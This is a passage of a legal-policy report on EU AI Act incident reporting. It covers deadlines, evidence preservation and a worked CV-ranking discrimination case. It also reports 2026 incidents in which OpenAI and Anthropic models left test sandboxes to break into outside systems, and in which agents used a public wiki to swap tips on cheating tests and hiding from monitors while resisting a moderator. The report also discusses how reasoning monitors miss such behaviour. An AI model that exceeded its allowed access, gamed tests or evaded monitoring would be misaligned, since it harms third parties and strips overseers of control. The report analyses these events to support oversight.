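After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link between the system and the death. In other cases, the severity of the incident affects how much of the 15 days a provider may use. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. The Act sets no deadline for the complete report. The European Commission's draft reporting template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has boxes for initial, follow-up and final reports, and for a combined initial and final report.

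The two-day limit for widespread infringements is easy to miss. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), omits it from the summary of deadlines in its non-binding guide to incident reports, where it mentions two days only for critical infrastructure. Widespread infringements include breaches of EU law that harm the collective interests of people in at least two Member States other than the one where the breach originated or the company responsible is established. They also include breaches with common features that the same operator commits in at least three Member States at once. The Commission says the event must also qualify as a serious incident. A discriminatory update that a provider installs for customers in France, Spain and Poland on the same day could easily meet this definition.

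### When an organisation becomes aware

The Act does not define awareness. Latvijas Banka lists the question among the subjects of the Commission's draft, but the September 2025 draft does not answer it.

Article 73 partly settles when an organisation becomes aware of a serious incident. A provider must report at once when it has established a probable causal link between the system and the incident. If awareness also required that link, the 15-day limit would never matter, because the report would already be due. An organisation can therefore become aware earlier, when it knows of the fault and the harm but is still investigating whether one caused the other. A rejected applicant's complaint that the tool is unfair will not normally be enough to make it aware, but a complaint together with figures that show a sudden drop in scores probably will. If the organisation leaves the complaint unread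 for a month, an authority may still count the 15 days from before anyone opened it.

It is also unclear whose awareness matters. "Where applicable" could mean that the deployer's knowledge counts only if the deployer has to report in the provider's place, or that it counts whenever the deployer finds out first. The draft supports both readings, because its passage on deadlines mentions only the provider, while its passage on critical infrastructure refers to the "provider/deployer".

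A good reason for the broader reading is that the employer receives the complaints and holds the applications, so it will often learn of a problem before the company does. If only the company's knowledge counted, the employer could leave an incident unreported for months without any deadline starting. But the broader reading can leave the company little time to report. If the employer discovers a fault on 6 March and mentions it on 16 March, the company has five days left. The company's safest course is to plan for the earlier date and to require same-day notice from the employer in the contract.

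The draft template has fields for the date of the incident, the date and time of detection, and the "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability". The Commission evidently expects these dates to differ, but the template does not specify which one starts the reporting period. The company should record all of them as well as the date the employer first knew.

### When the provider does not answer

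Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. The authorities may therefore hear about the incident from the deployer before the provider reports it.

If the employer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the employer instead, with the necessary changes. Under the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. The draft does not address weekends or automatic replies. An automatic reply should not count as an answer, because it does not show that anyone at the provider knows about the incident.

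An employer in this position does not know how the model works, but it can still report the tool's version, the period, the number of people affected and what its logs show. It can file this as an incomplete report and explain there what it could not find out. AESIA recommends that deployers have their own written procedure for reporting and keep the authority's contact details. In one of its examples, officials notice that a system disregards single-parent families who apply for aid, and they open a ticket with the provider. For a serious incident they should also phone the provider, because a ticket can easily wait in a queue for more than 24 hours.

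### Keeping the evidence intact

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but the Act does not require it to wait for their permission.

The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "altering" broadly, to include updating the software or changing the settings of the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. A well-meant repair could therefore break the rule. If the company's engineers install a corrected model over the faulty one on the first afternoon, nobody can later test the model that ranked the applicants.

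In practice, the company can follow this rule and still comply with Article 20, which requires it to correct a non-conforming system immediately. The employer stops using the tool, which protects applicants without altering the system. The company copies the model, prompt, settings and logs, records their digital fingerprints and runs its tests on the copy. It then tells the authority what changes it intends to make before making them.

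Read literally, the restriction applies only to investigations after the report, so a provider could alter the system freely for up to 15 days beforehand. A company that did so would have trouble explaining the changes and would lose its best evidence. A provider should therefore secure the system on the day it discovers the incident. This includes stopping automatic processes such as scheduled updates, log deletion and continuous learning, and asking the supplier of the language model not to retire the version concerned.

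The provider must also cooperate with the authorities. Under the Commission's draft, the provider should respond to them within 24 hours, so even a very small company needs someone available at weekends.

### Who receives the report

The provider sends the report to the market surveillance authority of the Member State where the incident occurred, or to several authorities if it occurred in several states. Under the draft guidance, a provider that does not know the exact place uses the deployer's place of business instead.

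Under Article 75(1a), added in 2026, providers supervised by the AI Office report to that office instead. The CV company builds its tool on another firm's language model, so it reports to the national authority. If the model's developer sold its own CV-ranking tool, it would normally report to the AI Office. An outside employer using that tool would still be under national supervision and would inform its national authority of the same incident. The AI Office passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is located, which may not be the employer's country. The two national authorities may then have to share information before either has all the details.

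A national authority that receives a report must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies.

### Reports under other laws

One event can trigger reports under several EU laws, each with its own recipient and deadline.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | First deadline |
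|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
| NIS 2, on cybersecurity | A significant incident at an essential or important entity | National cybersecurity response team or authority | 24 hours, with a fuller notice after 72 |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | A significant disruption of an essential service | National authority | 24 hours |
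| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident in a digital product | National cybersecurity response team | 24 hours, with a fuller notice after 72 |
| DORA, on digital resilience in finance | A major IT incident at a financial entity | Financial supervisor | Four hours after the entity classifies the incident as major |
| Medical Device Regulation | A serious incident with a device | Medical device authority | 15 days, or less for a death or a public health threat |

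The reporting duties have different triggers as well as different deadlines. The GDPR's duty to report breaches does not apply when a tool scores parents unfairly, because unfair scoring is not a breach of data security. It does apply if the tool emails 200 CVs to the wrong person, even if every score was right. If an attacker exploits a vulnerability in the tool to obtain the CVs, the Cyber Resilience Act may also apply. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers have had to report such attacks through a single EU-wide platform since 11 September 2026. Their final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available.

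The AI Act removes some of the duplication. Article 73(10) limits what makers of AI-based medical devices must report under the Act to infringements of fundamental rights, while device law covers injuries. Article 73(9) sets the same limit for Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties. If a bank's own credit-scoring system fails and also discriminates by postcode, the bank reports the failure to its financial supervisor under DORA and the discrimination under the AI Act.

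Official readings of these exceptions are not always reliable. AESIA tells an insulin pump manufacturer to report any incident, because life is a fundamental right. By that reasoning, manufacturers would have to report every injury, and the exception for medical devices would have no effect.

The Commission's draft applies the exemption too broadly. It exempts all AI systems in critical infrastructure from reporting anything except rights violations, because NIS 2 and the resilience directive cover those sectors. But Article 73(9) applies only if the provider is itself subject to equivalent reporting duties. A software company that sells a control system to an electricity grid may have no such duties, even though its customer does. If that system irreversibly damages a substation, the company should assume that the two-day limit applies. The Commission's reading would also leave very little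 for point (b) of the definition to cover.

### An unfinished draft

The Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft almost two months after that date. Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, and a Commission notice reprinted by EOC also listed the guidance for 2026. No final version seems to have appeared. Latvijas Banka's page, which reflects the 2026 amendments, still describes a draft.

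The draft needs substantive changes. Several lists end in placeholders, and the sentence on when to contact the outside body that certified a system breaks off after "if". The draft also counts machinery among the products covered by Article 73, which has been wrong since the amendments moved machinery to Section B of Annex I.

Industry's main objection is duplication. AFME (2025), which represents banks and other financial-market firms, wants the Commission to clarify that an event already reported under another law is not a reportable incident. BSA (2025), a software industry association, asks for alignment with existing EU rules and a proportionate definition of "serious incident". Filing the same facts on several forms in the first days of a crisis takes time away from solving it. But AFME's solution could lose information, because a report on an IT failure doesn't have to mention that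 the system also discriminated. A single form that several authorities can read would be better. The draft template at least has a field for other reporting obligations, which Freshfields expects will help authorities see how the same event is being handled elsewhere.

### The parental-leave case

The following case is separate from the complaint about a career break. The company and all its customers, including the employer, are established in France. The employer has used the CV-ranking tool since 3 January 2028. On 7 February the company replaced model 1.0.1 with model 1.0.2.

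On Monday 6 March, an HR analyst follows up a complaint that arrived on 1 March by searching the log for applicants returning from parental leave. In the five weeks before the update, recruiters shortlisted 50 of 250 such applicants, or 20%, the usual rate. In the four weeks since, they shortlisted 16 of 200, or 8%. The standard error for 200 applicants at a rate of 20% is 2.8 percentage points, so a drop of 12 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. These applicants' average score also fell by nine points on the day of the update, while other applicants' scores stayed the same.

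| Date | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | The employer considers itself aware of a serious incident. It suspends the tool and informs the company, then the authority | Scores and shortlisting rates, sorted by model version |
| 7 March | The company answers, so the employer need not report in its place. It cancels an update planned for the next day and secures the system | Copies and digital fingerprints of the model, prompt, settings and logs |
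| 8 March | The company concludes that the tool probably caused the harm | On a copy of model 1.0.2, the 200 CVs gain nine points on average if continuous employment replaces the leave. Model 1.0.1 shows no such difference |
| 8 March | It classifies the harm as an infringement of fundamental rights | 160 of the 200 applicants are women, and the fault appears across all types of vacancy |
| 8 March | It finds no widespread infringement | 191 of the applicants live in France and nine in Belgium |
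| 8 March | It sends the French authority an initial report | Dates, versions, number of people affected and test results |
| 9 March | It tells the authority that it will restore model 1.0.1, and then does so | An unaltered copy of model 1.0.2, stored separately |
| 21 March | Last date for the report | 15 days after the employer's discovery |

Whether the fault counts as an infringement of rights is open to dispute. EU equal-treatment law prohibits criteria that look neutral but put women at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them, and nothing suggests that returning from parental leave makes people worse at their jobs. The company's test shows that 24 of the 184 rejected applicants would have made the shortlist without the fault. The company could argue that 24 people are not a "large scale" and that the tool lowered their scores without excluding them. But at that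 rate the fault would keep 312 people off the shortlist in a year at this employer alone. The draft guidance also lists, as an example of a reportable infringement, a recruitment system that excludes people because of their gender. Reporting is the better decision, and an unnecessary report would do the company little harm.

The finding on widespread infringement depends on where a few applicants live. If five of them had lived in Germany, the fault would have affected people in two other Member States, and the deadline might have been 8 March. It is uncertain whether harm to so few people counts as harm to "collective interests". The company does not have to resolve that question if it sends an initial report within two days.

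By reporting early, the company also avoids a dispute about when awareness began. An authority could argue that the employer should have understood the complaint on 1 March, which would move the reporting deadline to 16 March. In the template, the company enters 7 February to 6 March as the period of the incident, 6 March as the date of detection and 8 March as the date it knew the incident was reportable, and it mentions the complaint of 1 March. No report is due under the GDPR's breach rules, NIS 2 or the Cyber Resilience Act, because there was no security breach and no essential service failed.

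If the company had waited until 21 March to report, it would have met the 15-day limit but still broken Article 73, because it had known since 8 March that its tool had probably caused the harm.

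## Incidents with general-purpose models in 2026

If the fault in the parental-leave case had come from the language model inside the CV-ranking tool, the model's provider might also have had to report it. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate reporting duty under Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act. Three incidents in the summer of 2026 raised questions about how this duty applies. All three happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing their own models, so one question was whether the Act covers a model before its release.

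### What providers must track and report

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but the article sets no deadline in days. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident in terms of an AI system, so model providers have to apply a definition that was written for systems.

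Most of the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk. The Commission accepts the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, providers monitor a model after release by collecting information about what it can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has, to judge whether its risks are still acceptable. Suggested methods include collecting users' feedback and watching public forums. Commitment 9 requires signatories to check media reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). They must also give users, outsiders and companies that build on the model a clear way to report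 incidents. The CV company could use this channel if it traced a fault to its supplier's model.

The Code sets these limits for the first report:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) | 5 days |
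| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. Most of the limits resemble those in Article 73, but the five-day limit has no equivalent there, because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49). The two-day and 15-day limits come from the Code, so a provider that has not signed it is required only to report "without undue delay". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, mistakenly attributes these two limits to Article 55 itself.

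The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The provider must also add an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from its monitoring, including near misses. It keeps the documents for at least five years.

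In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* describes it as an attempt to make reports more consistent and transparent. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. It expects providers to keep records continuously, because evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of it. act legal points out that the template has no field to indicate whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three.

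### OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks when some of them left the isolated test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for developers to share AI models and data sets, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models ran code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part and copied some private test data into a public data set.

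Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI received a security alert about unusual activity on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

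OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Its agents began leaving each other messages on an internal service on 12 May. In late May, one of its teams saw such messages and also saw that the agents had internet access they should not have had. The same service had an outage in early July, but the people who dealt with it did not understand how important this was. They repaired and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed.

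Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also informed the AI Office. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code's five-day limit ended on 25 July. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

### OpenAI agents on a German wiki

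DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language programming site that anyone can edit. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents used it to exchange tips on how to cheat on their test tasks and hide from human monitors. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, report more than 15,000 edits.

A volunteer moderator was the first to notice and began cleaning up the pages on 2 June. According to Willison's timeline, the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and created backup copies when pages disappeared. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst in early July. Researchers, including the head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the pages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. Reuters published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed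 the incident the next day.

OpenAI has not said when it found out. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials had known for weeks. The researchers suspect that they knew earlier, because the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The company denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation, describes the episode as a case of misalignment (a model not doing what people intended) and argues that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases.

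On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* rightly treats this as the most important missing detail. If OpenAI knew on 22 June, the Code's 15-day deadline was 7 July. If it learned only in mid-August, the deadline still passed before Reuters published the story. A report sent after publication would probably have been late, assuming OpenAI had to report the incident.

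Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more such sites besides the wiki. These included a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and several text-sharing sites, on which agents left more than 100 messages about a single task on cancer statistics, according to Fortune (2026).

### Anthropic models in three organisations' systems

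OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began checking on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents by the next day. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, and they broke into the real systems of three organisations.

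In the most serious case, four runs of one test reached the same company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to gain further access. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, contacted the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic informed EU officials, as OpenAI had about its own case, but does not specify whether Anthropic filed a formal report under Article 55. If Anthropic became aware of the incidents on 24 July, the Code's five-day limit would have ended on 29 July.

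### How the incidents came to light

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known activity | 12 May, inside OpenAI | May | April |
| Who noticed | An OpenAI team saw early signs; Hugging Face detected the attack | A moderator on 2 June; researchers in late August | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| Who made it public | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Reuters and the researchers on 4 September | Anthropic on 30 July |
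| What reached the AI Office | A notification from OpenAI | An incident report from OpenAI, date undisclosed | Information from Anthropic, form undisclosed |

Outside researchers brought the wiki activity to public attention, but OpenAI seems to have known about it before they did. The Next Web concludes instead that the researchers found it and that nobody responsible for monitoring had caught it. OpenAI may have failed in two ways: its monitoring did not stop the agents for weeks, and the company did not tell the public when it found out.

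Outsiders could find the agents because the agents wrote on public pages, and about half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. But the researchers had to infer who ran the agents from those names, server logs and visits to the site, while OpenAI could check its own records. Outsiders also could not have found messages that agents left on OpenAI's internal service. The moderator saw the activity first but had little reason to think it was anything but spam. The reporting channel that the Code requires helps only if such a person knows which company to contact.

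The Anthropic case shows that a complete log achieves little if nobody reads it. The transcripts had recorded the models' actions since April, and in some the models wrote that the target appeared to be real. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Random checks would probably not have been enough, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. Even a 10% sample would have had only a 47% chance of including at least one of them.

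Automated monitoring can cover every run, but only if the developer turns it on. OpenAI uses other models to monitor its agents' written reasoning, but it did not run these monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. It estimates that the current version of the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident specifically to detect the behaviour seen in it, so the estimate does not show how well the monitor would detect new kinds of behaviour.

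In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Küsters also argues that investigators can easily recognise suspicious reasoning in one transcript once they know what to look for, but an alarm has to find it among millions of transcripts without overwhelming staff with false alerts. OpenAI's estimate does not answer this objection because the company's account does not give the number of false alarms.

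Information also has to reach someone who can act on it. In the Hugging Face case, more than seven weeks passed between an OpenAI team's first observation and the alert on 19 July. OpenAI has since introduced rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop a run. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

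Outside reviewers had limited access when they examined the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI set the terms of the review and invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Nolan, the review covered roughly one week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued afterwards. The researchers had only a few days at the company's offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies they investigate for future access. The review is still better evidence than OpenAI's own account alone, but it could not have found the wiki activity.

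### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that its effect is unclear when a model escapes a test meant to be contained.

The case for the exemption rests mainly on its wording. Küsters argues that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the model was unreleased, the test was internal and Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. The exception for real-world testing does not obviously change this. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data, and an unplanned escape hardly fits that definition. A company can also fairly object to a fine for not reporting an incident if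 the law did not clearly require it to.

The most persuasive argument on the other side comes from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released in Europe and that its provider had duties under the Act. Testing it again was therefore not testing "before" release. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model did most of the damage and that Sol ran with fewer safeguards than customers get. But Article 55(1)(c) does not limit the duty to incidents among customers, and Sol played more than an incidental part in the breach.

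The research exemption still applies to unreleased models, although there is a good case for changing or clarifying the law. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which it lists separately from placing the model on the market. That duty can still be read as limited to models that companies release. The Code applies its incident commitments throughout a model's life, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. The reason for exempting research is also weaker once a test affects people who never agreed to take part.

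Herbosch concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This seems the better view. If the research model had acted alone, the argument based on Sol would not apply, even though Hugging Face would have suffered much the same harm.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers the other two cases. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly said whether it applies to the agents on the wiki. In Anthropic's case, one of the three models was an internal research model. The other two, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, have product names, but Anthropic does not give the date of each run, so it is unclear whether they were on the market at the time. The companies informed the AI Office, but this does not settle the question, because a cautious company may report an incident without accepting that it had to.

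Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from tests before release, through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism. He compares this with aviation, where independent accident investigators also cover test flights. The comparison is apt because companies deliberately test for dangerous abilities before they know whether a model is safe to release.

### Was the harm serious?

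All three incidents were unexpected by any sensible baseline, but Article 55 requires a report only if an incident was serious. The Hugging Face breach did not kill or injure anyone, and nothing suggests that it irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A provider could argue that copying data and stealing credentials did not cause "serious harm to property" either, since the owner still has the data.

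This defence is weak for a company that has signed the Code. The Code's five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks, and OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". If a company has not signed, the authorities would need to show one of the four harms in the Act. They might rely on the right to data protection if the private data was about identifiable people. The same applies to the several hundred rows in the Anthropic case, but Anthropic does not describe their contents.

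The wiki case is the most doubtful example of a serious incident. As The Next Web observes, nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. The best argument for treating it as serious is that the agents took over somebody else's site, resisted a moderator's attempts to remove them and tried to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that this amounted to a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputes. Even if Olejnik is right, an attempt that causes no serious harm does not meet the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49).

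However, the wiki may have belonged in the report on Hugging Face. The Code requires providers to include patterns that they can reasonably assume to be connected with a serious incident. OpenAI told Reuters that the two cases were unrelated and that a report on Hugging Face would not have covered the wiki. But in its own account of the breach, OpenAI describes agents that left notes on external systems during training, which other agents found and used to collaborate. This is very similar to what happened on the wiki. OpenAI could still object that the Code refers to patterns found by monitoring after release, whereas these agents were in training or under test.

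### The Commission's questions

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. In August 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, who confirmed without naming them that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests.

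The questions concerned three subjects:

- how companies protect their models, including against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the safety advice they receive;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

A company must answer such a request. If it does not, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* On 11 September a Commission spokesman mentioned the power to restrict, withdraw or recall models, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports.

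dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relying on Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient. Its security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

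Both companies sell models in the EU and must protect and monitor them, so the Commission can make these requests about how they do so even if the exemption in Article 2(8) covers the incidents. It would need to resolve the dispute over that exemption before it could fine a company for failing to report an incident that involved only an unreleased model.

According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

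That last question concerns the main safeguard that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach. The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. But according to Nolan, when OpenAI launched its Astra model in September, its own evaluations had found a substantial decline in how much the model's reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. OpenAI may therefore be learning less from each transcript, even though it reads more of them. A useful answer to the Commission would state how much deliberately planted misbehaviour the monitor catches in Astra and in its predecessor, how many false alarms it raises, and how much it catches from actions alone.

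By early December 2026, neither company's answers were public, and the Commission had announced no finding, order or fine. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the requests, if necessary with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies tell it about their models, because the Act's most demanding obligations depend largely on the providers' own declarations.

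## How authorities and courts use the record

An authority that doubts a provider's statements can demand the records behind them. Courts, equality bodies and rejected applicants can also obtain some of these records, but through different procedures and for different purposes. Suppose that in 2029 the French authority examines the CV-ranking tool after a series of complaints about career breaks.

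### What a national authority can demand

If an authority makes a reasoned request, the company must supply everything needed to show that the tool meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2. *Article 21* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires it to give access to the automatic logs, as far as it controls them. The employer keeps the main log, so the authority will usually have to ask the employer as well. Article 74 allows this by extending the EU's general law on product surveillance to deployers such as the employer, and that law lets authorities demand data in any format. If the company still has its own copy of the log without names, the authority can compare the two, starting with any score that appears in only one.

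Under the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 74*, authorities also have full access to the documentation and to the data sets the provider used for training, validation and testing, as far as their task requires it. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity, and only after tests based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

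The CV-ranking tool's source code might not reveal the penalty for career breaks, which could sit in the model's weights rather than in the program that reads a CV and calls the model. Article 74 does not mention weights, so it is uncertain whether an authority could demand them as "source code". The authority may not need them, because the law on product surveillance lets inspectors acquire a product under a cover identity, and Article 74 allows them to do this remotely. An inspector could pose as a customer and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break.

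The type of system determines which authority is responsible. If a bank uses AI to score borrowers, its financial supervisor normally checks the system. If the same bank buys the CV-ranking tool, the ordinary authority checks it, because hiring has no direct connection with financial services.

### Access for equality bodies

The original Act let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documents directly. Under the 2026 amendments to Article 77, they must ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary and pass it on "without undue delay".

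This spares the company from answering several authorities at once, and it means that people who know how to read a log handle the request. But the Act sets no deadline in days, and a log kept for six months could expire while the authorities are still processing the request. The amendments preserve any power under other laws to ask a company directly. An equality body that has such a power should first use it to ask the employer to preserve the records. If the documents do not settle the matter, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

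### Inspections by the AI Office

Article 75a gives the AI Office detailed powers over the systems it supervises. The Office would not inspect the CV company, but it would supervise a competing tool from the developer of the underlying model.

The AI Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, it can be fined for incorrect or misleading statements. It must answer a request made by decision. During an inspection, officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

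The AI Office can also order a company to explain its system and to keep data it would otherwise delete. The amendments give the Office these powers in addition to those of an ordinary market surveillance authority, so a national authority cannot use Article 75a to stop a log from being deleted. It would have to demand a copy at once or find a basis in national law for ordering the company to keep the log. Logs may be deleted long before the AI Office acts, because it can act on an infringement for five years after the infringement ends, while the minimum retention period for logs is six months.

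For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes further, letting the Commission demand model weights as well as source code, and the same level of access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what it does with the model. This is unusual in a law that otherwise requires logs, but sensible, because a developer that could watch the tests could prepare the model for them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. By contrast, OpenAI invited the reviewers of the Hugging Face breach and set the terms of their review.

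### Fines

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives the maximum fines as amended in 2026. For large firms the higher of the two figures applies, and for small and medium-sized firms the lower. The last two columns assume that the CV company has 80 staff and a turnover of €20 million, and that the employer has a turnover of €2 billion.

| Infringement | Maximum | CV company | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
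| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €1.4 million | €140 million |
| Breach of the listed duties of providers or deployers | €15 million or 3% | €600,000 | €60 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% | €200,000 | €20 million |

The list behind the middle row includes the duties in Articles 16 and 26 but not those in Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports. A provider that fails to report a serious incident therefore faces whatever penalty national law sets for other infringements. An authority could also argue that the provider's quality management system was deficient. Article 17 requires that system to include procedures for monitoring and incident reporting, and Article 16, which is on the list, refers to Article 17. Under Article 75c, the AI Office can impose fines of up to €15 million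 or 3% for breaches of any applicable provision, whether or not it is on the list.

The table also shows that misleading an authority carries a lower maximum fine than most of the breaches a company might want to hide. Other rules partly offset this incentive to mislead. In setting a fine, authorities consider whether the company reported the infringement itself, how well it cooperated, what it did for the people affected and whether it acted intentionally. A dated record can reduce the fine if it shows a prompt repair, or increase it if it shows a warning that nobody followed up. For providers of general-purpose models, *Article 101* of the AI Act sets the same maximum, 3% or €15 million, for misleading answers as for the breach itself.

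The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order. The limit per day is 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", which is ambiguous. For a group with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day if the 5% applies to average daily turnover, but €500 million a day if it applies to annual turnover. The higher figure could hardly meet the same article's requirement that penalties be proportionate.

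### An applicant's right to an explanation

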